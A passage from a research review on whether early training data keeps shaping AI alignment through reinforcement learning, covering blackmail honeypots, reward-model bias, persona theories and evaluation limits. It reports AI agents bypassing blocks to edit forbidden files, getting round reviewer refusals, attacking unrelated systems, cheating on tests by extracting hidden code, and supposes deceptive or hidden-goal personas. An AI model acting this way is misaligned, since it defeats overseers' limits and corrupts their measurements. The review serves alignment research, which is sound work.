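The results conflict less than their headlines do. Both companies used versions of the same blackmail scenario, and in both experiments the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better than the one trained without them. OpenAI's negative result comes mainly from other agent tests, such as whether the model cheats on impossible programming tasks, and Anthropic's post reports no such comparison for those tests.

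The table lists the differences that could explain the rest.

| Possible explanation | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | An AI chooses a good or bad action in a risky scenario | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories that explain the AI's reasons | Partly: Anthropic compared types of document before RL |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | Up to 350 million tokens | Partly: Anthropic varied the amount before RL |
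| Insertion point | After pretraining | After pretraining | Not in either experiment |
| Later safety training | None | RL on harmlessness, with extra fine-tuning on good conduct in two versions | Not as an explanation for the difference |
| Kind of test | Multiple choice, chat and agent tests | Honeypots, constitution questions and an automated audit | Yes: OpenAI gave all three kinds to the same models |

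The amount of text and the point at which it was added don't explain the difference in results well, because both were about the same in the two experiments. Either could still affect how well the method works. Anthropic's results were still improving at 350 million tokens, and OpenAI's researchers suggest that using more documents, or adding them earlier, might have worked better in their experiment.

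The kind of test matters, since the effect in OpenAI's models faded as the tests became less like the documents. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's documents were also very unlike the honeypots and still reduced blackmail.

The most likely remaining explanations are the type of document and the later safety training. OpenAI's documents described what various AI systems did, whereas Anthropic's described in detail who the model itself was supposed to be and why it should act that way. Later training then rewarded behaviour that fitted the description. A laboratory could separate the two explanations by training one model on each set of documents, then putting copies of both through reasoning RL, with and without safety training. Neither company reports having done this.

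Baines and colleagues provide some evidence by keeping the documents the same and changing the post-training method. They again used the charter for dispatching ships. When they fine-tuned a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on examples, earlier training on documents about the charter raised the rate at which it followed the rules by 34%, compared with a control. When they used RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and the models came to prefer profit with or without the documents.

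The reward didn't favour either motive, since following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship in every training task. If post-training only gave the model evidence about which character to play, RL should not have changed its earlier preference. RL may have changed it because picking the cheapest ship is easier than applying several rules, particularly without room to reason. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage at the start, which shrank only slightly over 256 steps of RL. This supports the view that the form of RL matters, although 256 steps on one narrow task are very different from a commercial training run.

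No experiment here included long agent tasks in which misconduct earned a higher score. Geodesic Research, whose synthetic documents OpenAI used, mainly studies this kind of problem. *Announcing Geodesic Research* argues that RL for skills on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, and that misalignment learned this way may be hard to remove. The group's stated mission is to find starting points for RL whose alignment lasts through the rest of training.

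### Reward models keep some of their base model's values

Early data can also affect the final model through the reward. In classic preference training, the reward comes from a second model, called the reward model. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, so it has its own early training data.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The effect size was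 medium by the usual statistical standard.

The researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, both before and after post-training. To describe the difference between two models, they treated one as if it had come from the other through reward training. Apart from a constant, the implied reward for an answer y to a prompt x is then proportional to

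log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities the two models give to that answer. An answer has a high implied reward if the second model finds it much more probable than the first does. The researchers also weighted this by how likely either model was to give the answer, so that rare tokens wouldn't dominate. Moving from Gemma to Llama, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairs they compared. The gap between the two words generally grew with model size.

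They then trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, with identical preference data and settings. In the run they followed most closely, the gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs with different amounts of data, reducing the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 preferences. The same amount didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen.

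In a pair of reward models from another team, a large gap remained after training on more than 630,000 preference comparisons. That team used an extra training term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the bias. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary preference training needs more than 630,000 comparisons to remove the bias.

The study is good evidence that a reward model's starting point can still matter after a realistic amount of preference training. It is weaker evidence about which data were responsible, since Gemma and Llama also differ in architecture and training methods. Ranking single words is also very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. Christian and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Murthy and colleagues, which tracked value trade-offs in language models through preference training and also found that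 differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear.

The finding makes it harder to classify reward design as independent of training history. A learned reward model might pass on its base model's preferences to every model it helps to train, unlike a program that checks whether code runs, which has no base model. A developer can look for this effect by training reward models from two different base models on the same preference data and comparing their scores.

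### Reversion to pretraining behaviour

Ji and colleagues claimed in 2025 that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining, an effect they call alignment elasticity. Tice and colleagues write that the evidence from Ji and colleagues suggests the influence of pretraining grows with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data.

If this is right, it helps some strategies that depend on training history and hurts others. A developer who taught good behaviour throughout pretraining could expect the model to return to it after being disturbed. But if the developer added that behaviour only in midtraining or fine-tuning, later training might bring back the model's earlier behaviour.

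Tice and colleagues looked for such a reversion by fine-tuning their models further on code and multiple-choice questions. The models did not drift back to the base models' misalignment rates, which counts against a general tendency to revert. However, the models were small, and the extra training used supervised examples, not RL.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports the opposite for the email agent that Li and colleagues had trained not to harm the company's staff. Li and colleagues released two versions of Qwen3-32B, one given only alignment fine-tuning and one first midtrained on a specification. Both were somewhat worse than the original model at difficult science questions. Further training on harmless data, using the model's own written reasoning, restored this ability but also moved both versions' misalignment back towards the original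 model's level.

This erosion was smaller in the version with midtraining. Midtraining may therefore make good behaviour more durable, even when fine-tuning alone can produce the same behaviour at first. Li and colleagues could not have detected this benefit because they compared models right after fine-tuning. However, the result comes from a single training run, and the later training again didn't include RL.

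Anthropic's explanation for blackmail involves another kind of reversion, in which a model falls back on behaviour learned in pretraining because its situation is unfamiliar, without any further training. Researchers can test for this kind by changing the situation, for instance by giving the assistant another name or adding tools. To test for reversion that appears after further training, they have to continue training the model and repeat the same test. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

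### Skills after reinforcement learning

There is clearer evidence that pretraining affects what a model can do after RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. For a given amount of RL, a model's prediction error at the end of pretraining was a good guide to its puzzle score afterwards. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

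The kind of pretraining data can affect how much a model gains from RL more than the model's size does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and measured how much RL improved its answers to competition mathematics problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning substantially increased the gain from RL. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original data scored higher overall, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller model did.

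These studies concern capability, and their results may not carry over to values. In chess and mathematics, the reward measures the same skill that pretraining taught, so RL builds on that skill. But a reward for finishing a task may not depend on honesty, or it may favour a model that cheats.

RL can also shift a model's behaviour some way from where it started. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. If RL can change conduct in the same way, a developer who finds that a base model almost never cheats can't assume this will hold after training that rewards cheating.

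## Arguments about whether history will matter in far more capable systems

Nobody can yet test how long the effects of early training last in far more capable systems, so researchers argue from how training works. Some expect later training to erase whatever a model took from early text, while others expect it to keep building on characters the model learned from human writing.

The case for washing out has four premises:

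1. Reward strengthens behaviour that scores well, wherever it came from.
2. RL takes up a growing share of training.
3. Pretraining already has only a minor influence on alignment.
4. A system that keeps learning beyond human knowledge needs some other standard of success, which gradually replaces what it took from people.

### Reward selects behaviour

If a bluff scores well, RL reinforces it equally whether the model copied it from a novel or found it by accident. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* applies this to Agent-4, an imagined future system trained mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. Agent-4 develops whatever goals make it perform best, and these differ from the goals in its written specification. The piece compares Agent-4 to a CEO who obeys regulations only as far as he must.

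Another cited case comes from Replit, a company that makes coding tools. Its staff told an agent not to edit a critical file, but the agent edited it anyway. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to bypass the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. The case shows that finishing a task can conflict with obeying an instruction, but it's unclear whether RL or the imitation of careless programmers was to blame.

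RL does score behaviour without regard to where it came from, but this doesn't establish that early training data will lose its effect. The score also ignores the motive behind the behaviour, so it can't favour one motive over another that produces the same behaviour. Early data loses its effect only if, at least some of the time, the intended motive scores worse than some rival or is harder for training to reach.

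### The growing share of RL

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes AI companies' shift from scaling pretraining to scaling RL. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of about a million. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, but OpenAI quietly retired it, and companies turned to large amounts of RL on existing pretrained models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training.

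Exact figures for RL's share of training compute are hard to find. AI Futures Project cited an analysis suggesting that reasoning training would grow from 1–10% of compute to 50% by 2026. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, says that the coding company Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the data on RL scaling thin.

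Even accurate compute figures would be a poor measure of influence on values. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas an RL task might take 1,000 tokens to produce a single score. On that crude count, RL would need about 99.9% of all training tokens to provide as many corrections as pretraining. The count probably understates RL's influence, because RL corrects the assistant's own conduct directly. AI Futures Project says it knows of no formal argument that a share of compute equals a share of values, though its forecasters expect the two to be related.

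Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its RL method produced log-linear gains over a long period of training, meaning that each equal improvement required multiplying the amount of training by the same factor. This suggests that RL can keep changing a model's skills for a long time. However, the results cover only mathematics, science and coding, and a model's values might change faster, slower or hardly at all.

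### Whether pretraining is already a minor influence

AI Futures Project thinks pretraining is a minority influence on alignment and that both kinds of post-training, for values and for problem-solving, matter much more. Its forecasters point out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from science fiction. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about animals. The forecasters think Claude's unwanted habits, such as flattering users, also come more often from what post-training rewarded than from pretraining text.

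They also discuss a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude constantly exploits flaws in scoring. This made the model more likely to do so. Every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour then sharply reduced the tendency. Some of it remained after RL that taught only the format of answers, and a slight increase remained in one other condition, which the paper doesn't explain. The experiment supports the view that training directly against a behaviour can overcome the effect of documents describing it. It gives less reason to expect the same from RL on mathematics, which doesn't address the behaviour.

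In a comment under the post, a reader points out another gap. In unfamiliar situations, a model may fall back on characters from pretraining, as Anthropic's researchers later said Claude did when it resorted to blackmail. An influence that is minor on average could therefore be major in the rare situations that most worry alignment researchers.

The Claude examples also compare two parts of training history, and show that post-training on examples of good conduct can outweigh web text. But if RL on tasks grew enough to erase the effects of pretraining, it could also erase the effects of character training that came just before it. The argument favours late character training over early documents only if the character training comes last or continues alongside the task training.

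### Learning beyond human text

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes a more radical argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that random actions would almost never found a company or invent a science, and he sees only two workable ways for a system to do such things. It can imitate skilled humans, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.

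Imitating humans copies their scruples along with their skills, but searching for any route to an objective does not. In Byrnes's example, a rule against lying becomes, under such a search, a rule against getting caught. He thinks LLMs get almost all their abilities from imitation and doesn't expect today's LLMs to be ruthless. But he expects superintelligence to come either from another kind of AI that overtakes LLMs or from LLMs modified to learn far beyond human data. In both cases, he argues, the extra power has to come from consequentialism.

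To explain why this would dilute early training, Byrnes imagines millions of LLMs in a sealed box with a virtual world, running for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans began with no science or industry and invented both without outside help. To do something similar, the LLMs would need a process for selecting which new ideas to keep. If they keep whatever seems right to them, errors accumulate. Byrnes concludes that the process must depend on what works, and that after enough centuries this standard would determine everything, with almost no influence left from pretraining.

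One objection to the conclusion is that the weights don't have to change, since an LLM could keep its discoveries as notes in its context window, the text it can read at one time. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes replies by imagining an LLM trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it couldn't make progress beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a chain of concepts before it writes each token.

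Commenters reply that written notes carry conclusions from the last layer back to the first, and that RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to how it reads. One adds that automating AI research might need far less conceptual novelty than inventing linear algebra. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, but it would be a fair test of whether a model needs new weights to learn a large amount of new material.

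It's also unclear whether judging by what works must displace everything else. A mathematical proof can be checked without rewarding dishonesty. People invented science through trial and error and remained capable of kindness. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolved in humans and that nobody knows how to build into AI. One commenter asks whether a good enough imitator would pick up those instincts too. If it did, it might choose projects that fit its existing values, and success in them would then strengthen those values.

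Developers could also repeat character training as the system learns. Such training works partly because, in human text, honest words usually follow a promise to be honest. The further a system moves from that text, the less reason there is to expect the promise to have the same effect. A frozen copy of the original model could act as a judge instead, but the learning system might find ways to fool it.

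Byrnes gives good reason to doubt that early data would control the behaviour of a system that updates itself on its own results for a very long time. His argument is weaker for a model with a fixed amount of training, because the dilution of early data he describes takes time.

### When several motives earn the same reward

The argument that training history will still matter in far more capable systems starts from the fact that different motives can earn the same reward. The behavioral selection model, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes training as selecting among patterns of thought that influence a system's behaviour. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces leads training to reinforce it.

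Very different patterns can earn high reward in training. A coding agent might fix a bug because it wants a high score, because it wants to help the user, or because it has a collection of habits that happen to score well together. It might also have an unrelated long-term goal and fix the bug so that developers deploy it with that goal intact. If all of these patterns earn the same reward throughout training, the result depends on which were likely to form in the first place, and early data can affect that.

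Exact ties in reward may be uncommon, since honesty would have to lose no reward across millions of tasks. Even a tie may not preserve the influence of earlier training. RL without written reasoning moved Baines and colleagues' models towards pursuing profit, although following the charter earned the same score.

### A toy model of selection against a prior

A toy model with two motives shows how much a good starting point is worth. The intended motive begins with odds of 9 to 1 over a rival, and each training update multiplies the rival's relative odds by 1.01 because the rival earns slightly more reward. The odds are even after n updates, where

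n = ln(starting odds) / ln(multiplier).

The number of updates is the logarithm of the head start divided by the logarithm of the rival's gain per update. Here that is ln 9 / ln 1.01, or about 221.

| Starting odds for the intended motive | Rival's relative gain per update | Updates until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 1% | 221 |
| 81 to 1 | 1% | 442 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.5% | 441 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.1% | 2,198 |
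| 9 to 1 | 0% | Never |

Raising the intended motive's starting odds from 9:1 to 81:1 cuts the rival's initial share from 10% to about 1.2%, but only doubles the time the rival takes to catch up. Halving the rival's reward advantage has almost the same effect. After 1,000 updates with a 1% advantage, the rival leads by about 2,300:1 from the worse start and 260:1 from the better one, so the intended motive has practically disappeared in both cases.

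If a rival motive consistently earns more reward, better data therefore only delays its takeover. The delay could still matter if training ends first, or if developers use it to find and fix the flaw in the reward. If the two motives earn equal reward, better data provides lasting safety, because a lead of 9 to 1 or 81 to 1 never shrinks. If the intended motive earns more, it eventually wins at either starting ratio, and data only affects how long that takes.

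Tice and colleagues added documents about aligned AI, which raised the odds of the aligned choice in their base models from about 1.2:1 to about 10:1. If those choices represented competing motives, the documents would have roughly the same effect as 212 extra updates at a 1% disadvantage. But the choices may not represent motives at all, and one update in the toy model doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of real training.

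The toy model also omits one way that early data could have a larger effect. It gives the rival some influence from the start, whereas real RL can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. If early data reduces a kind of cheating to one in a million attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears in 100,000 attempts. At one in a thousand, it would appear about 100 times. But a more capable model may find the cheat by reasoning, and the advantage of cheating may grow as the model gets better at it.

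*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* uses a similar analogy, in which traders with different predictions bet on what comes next. Pretraining bankrupts the traders who predict nonsense, and post-training moves money between those who are still rich. On this view, early data determines which characters later training can easily strengthen, even when it doesn't determine which one ends up strongest.

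### Why training might keep the persona

In the toy model, both motives are already present, but RL can also create new ones. Marks and colleagues point out that randomly initialized neural networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL, without human games to imitate. Those systems have no character learned from human text, so proponents of the persona selection model have to explain why post-trained language models would be different.

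Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to refine the Assistant, a character the model can already simulate, rather than build a new agent from scratch. The first is that post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has. The second is that a model that can simulate people with all sorts of goals already has flexible machinery for pursuing goals, and adapting that machinery is easier than building a replacement. They compare this reuse to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

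Some independent evidence suggests that models reuse what they learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content in a base model's internal activity as accurately as in versions trained to follow instructions. Post-training rearranged this information but did not create it. This finding is about the model's representations and does not show whether the model also keeps its goals.

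Other findings suggest that post-training can add abilities that base models lack. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) discusses evidence that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating text themselves, which base models cannot. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but another in which small models appeared to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

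How much early data matters also depends on whether goals can exist outside the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this, with names taken partly from a popular drawing of a shoggoth, an alien creature, behind a friendly mask. The last column lists what each view implies for training history.

| View | Where goals come from | What early text would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters that the model simulates | All goal-directed behaviour |
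| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses among them | How each character behaves, but not always which one appears |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | Both the actor and the role |
| Author or narrative | An implied author, or the direction of a story | The kinds of story the model continues |
| Shoggoth | The underlying model, which may have alien goals | Mainly the mask |

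The router view shows how a system could deceive people without any deceptive character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so neither character lies, but the system as a whole misleads the user. Adding honest characters to the training data might not prevent this.

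Marks and colleagues report an odd result that fits several of these views. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 should solve a probability problem or write a program for poisoning a city's water. When they had the model continue the message, the coin landed on the probability problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning program 1%. Across many such pairs, its base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% probability.

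The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Perhaps the underlying model has preferences of its own, or perhaps the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour operates through personas. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, he says reward hacking may be an exception, because it may come from a drive to maximise reward that isn't fully part of the Assistant.

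Marks and colleagues expect that scaling up post-training may weaken the first of their two supports, because more training gives a model more chances to learn something new. They are less sure about the second, but reuse might stop being the easiest solution if developers trained AI on tasks unlike anything a person does, such as interpreting genomic data or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. They report an impression, rather than a measurement, that the persona selection model held up during 2025.

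The exact wording of a prompt matters much less now than it did with the early chatbots, which is consistent with both sides of the argument. RL may have moved models away from predicting web text, or it may have strengthened one human-like character over everything else that a base model can produce.

### How one generation of AI shapes the next

Marks and colleagues point out that descriptions of existing AI systems enter the text on which companies train later ones, so each generation could help define for the next what an AI assistant is. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes a more direct influence, because companies often train a new model on its predecessor's successful answers and written reasoning.

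Forethought cites experiments suggesting that this material could pass on values, even though developers choose most of it because it solves problems. In some, a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, a student came to view a particular subject favourably although another model had filtered the teacher's answers to prevent this. Forethought expects developers to overcome such inheritance fairly easily for specific, noticeable behaviours, but less easily for broad attitudes.

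Not every model inherits in this way. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without distillation, which would have meant training on the output of other companies' models. Descriptions of earlier assistants can still reach such a model through ordinary text, unless the developer filters them out.

People also keep old behaviour in place in newer models. OpenAI writes its behavioural rules for the next zero to three months, but Forethought expects such rules to last much longer. Changing them takes agreement between many teams, and companies know from billions of conversations how the current rules work in practice. Customers also build software that relies on models refusing certain requests. If capabilities rose very quickly, managers might keep the old rules because they had no time to write new ones. Forethought notes, however, that customers' habits can't lock in behaviour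 for uses that don't exist yet.

This kind of persistence doesn't require the effects of early data to last through RL. If every training run erased the effects of pretraining, but the company then taught each new model the same rules, the models would still resemble each other. Forethought's argument about institutions therefore supports writing good rules now, but gives little support for adding documents about good AI to the pretraining corpus.

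### A persona without an example to follow

Early data could keep its influence and still fail to make a superintelligence safe. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument, then points out that no training text describes a real superintelligence. The AI would have to infer how its character thinks about things that no character in its data has understood.

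To illustrate present systems, the post uses the example of a robot heading to a coffee machine with a baby in its path. A friendly persona affects both which plans the model considers and which one it picks, so it doesn't kick the baby aside. A superintelligence would face choices involving concepts that human language lacks. RL on programming and mathematics would extend the persona to cover them, which is very different from how people develop their values as they grow up. The post predicts that the resulting values will differ from those people would reach by reflecting.

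One commenter replies that developers reinforce a model's traits throughout post-training, so those traits should mostly persist, with no sudden break when the model becomes superintelligent. The commenter worries instead about a persona that resents its work but hides this until it believes it no longer needs human approval. Another commenter points out that people who made themselves far more intelligent wouldn't have an example to follow either. A third suggests that developers need only align human-level AI researchers, which could then work on the harder problem. The effects of early data would then have to last through a smaller increase in capability, but the systems working on the harder problem would be ones whose alignment partly depends on those effects.

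### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect the effects of early data to shrink when misconduct consistently earns more reward, so an experiment that rewards cheating heavily and finds more cheating does little to show which side is right. They disagree about tasks where honest and dishonest methods appear to score the same. If two models with different training histories receive more and more RL on such tasks, those who think the effects of early data persist expect the difference between the models to level off. Those who think the effects wash out expect it to keep shrinking, because long training will find some small advantage that the designers missed.

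According to the persona selection model, a dangerous assistant should show recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and changing the characters in its early data should change which of these traits appear. If AI Futures Project is right, misconduct should instead look increasingly like a drive to finish tasks, and systems trained on similar tasks should resemble each other even if their early data differed.

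Byrnes's argument implies that good conduct fades in systems that keep updating their weights, as more of what they know comes from their own discoveries. If a system's existing values guide what it learns, its conduct should stay roughly stable instead. If Forethought is right about inheritance through data, a new model should share with its predecessors some attitudes that nobody rewarded or wrote into its rules. This resemblance should weaken when developers leave earlier models' output, and texts about those models, out of its training data.

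## Strategies that rely on training objectives, tests and oversight

Nobody knows whether early training data will still matter in far more capable systems, so some researchers work on methods that don't require it to. Reward design, evaluations, oversight and control all act late in training or on the finished model. Each depends on some other assumption, and can also come to depend on training history in ways that are easy to overlook.

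### Reward design

Reward design means choosing what to score in RL and how to score it. Developers aim to give the most reward to the behaviour they want. If they succeed, the toy model of competing motives predicts that the intended motive eventually becomes dominant from any starting odds, and that good early data only makes this happen sooner.

For RL to make a model behave well, the score has to reflect what developers want even when the model finds methods they didn't foresee. A score based only on whether a program passes its tests also rewards programs that fake the result. Good conduct must also carry over to situations that RL didn't cover, since an agent that learned to report honestly on code might still mislead a patient.

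In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how far good conduct rewarded in training carries over to other situations. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm, and twelve subject areas, including law and engineering. A language model wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one area, with criteria for a good answer. In one example, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before an important visitor arrives in 50 minutes. This requires a software update, and most of the robots are busy. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and suggests, at most, updating a few idle robots with a way to undo the change.

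The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. They trained one on OpenAI's standard RL data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained on the trait conversations averaged 0.61 and the other averaged 0.41.

They also ran 53 independently built tests of deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version, the 5% contained only health conversations. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and it scored 0.40 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.14 for the standard model.

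The objective seems to have caused the improvement. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, it did not improve significantly on any of them, so the content of the conversations alone can't explain the gain.

Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. It also did at least as well as the standard model on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

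Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average advantage was only 3.6 points. The benefit in real use may therefore be smaller than 9.1 points, or these tests may leave less room for improvement.

Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser also lowered the trait-trained model's average score less than the standard model's, by 0.12 compared with 0.25. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice did less damage to the trait-trained model too, but in that test the researchers compared it with a model that had had no RL, so any large amount of RL might have given similar protection.

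Tests that look different may still measure the same tendency. Jagadeesh and colleagues base their hypothesis on this idea. They argue that if a few broad traits explain much of a model's behaviour, training those traits should improve results on many tests at once. Their data support this only weakly. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between two alignment tests was about 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

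The study also depends on training history more than its design suggests, since both models had the same starting point. Drawing on the persona account, the researchers suggest that a model may learn characters in pretraining, that a little fine-tuning brings one out only shallowly, and that RL on good conduct entrenches it. If so, the same 5% might do less for a model that had never learned such a character. Researchers could test this by giving the same trait RL to two base models with different early training data about AI.

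History can also enter through the grader, as it did with the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied.

Results from commercial models are even harder to attribute to the reward. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI improved several parts of training, from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during RL, so Astra's better conduct can't show how much each contributed.

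### What a clean test result shows

An evaluation measures what a finished model does, so testers can run it without knowing anything about the training data. They assume instead that the test situations represent those the model will encounter in use, that the model behaves the same way in both, and that they can tell a pass from a failure.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of situations, and testers draw n situations at random. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

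p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes every test, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about three divided by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, this gives the earlier figure of 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handled a million such situations a day would fail about 3,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

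This calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the 1,000 tests are ten scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and a model that passes one version of a scenario nearly always passes the others, the tests give about as much information as ten independent tests, so the limit is 26%.

If a share s of real situations lies outside the pool that testers drew from, then

overall failure rate = (1 − s) × p_tested + s × p_new.

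The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in familiar and new situations, weighted by how often each occurs. If 1% of situations are new and the model fails in half of them, those failures add 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate, which is more than the 0.3% limit for all the familiar situations. Repeating the old tests a million more times wouldn't help, because they contain no information about the failure rate in new situations, p_new.

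To estimate p_new, a developer needs an assumption about how the model generalises. The model's training history can provide evidence for this assumption. If the training data included many accounts of AI systems that stop and ask, the developer might expect the model to do the same when it finds a stray password. Other evidence can come from the model's internal activity, the behaviour of earlier models, or tests that differ widely from one another and from the training tasks.

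OpenAI tried to get evidence of this last kind for Astra. It built the table's two tests of refusals and warnings only after training had finished. It wrote the test with the planted system after the Hugging Face attack in July, and built no training tasks to match it. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
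| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted system outside the assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

These improvements are large, even though OpenAI's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions only in other tasks. But the company warns that a result of zero in such a test doesn't establish that Astra will stay within limits elsewhere.

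The UK government's AI Security Institute found a case in which Astra didn't. It also gave the model difficult hacking tasks, but in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked simulated open-source projects unrelated to the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Testing only the explicit wording would have underestimated the failure rate under the other wording by a factor of 30. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute is still studying how much that influenced the model's actions.

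Testers can run a test without knowing what the training data contained, but they need some knowledge of it to interpret a pass, because they have to decide whether the situation was new to the model. Without that knowledge, they can't distinguish generally good conduct from the narrow success that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had on blackmail tests.

### When the model cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

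| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

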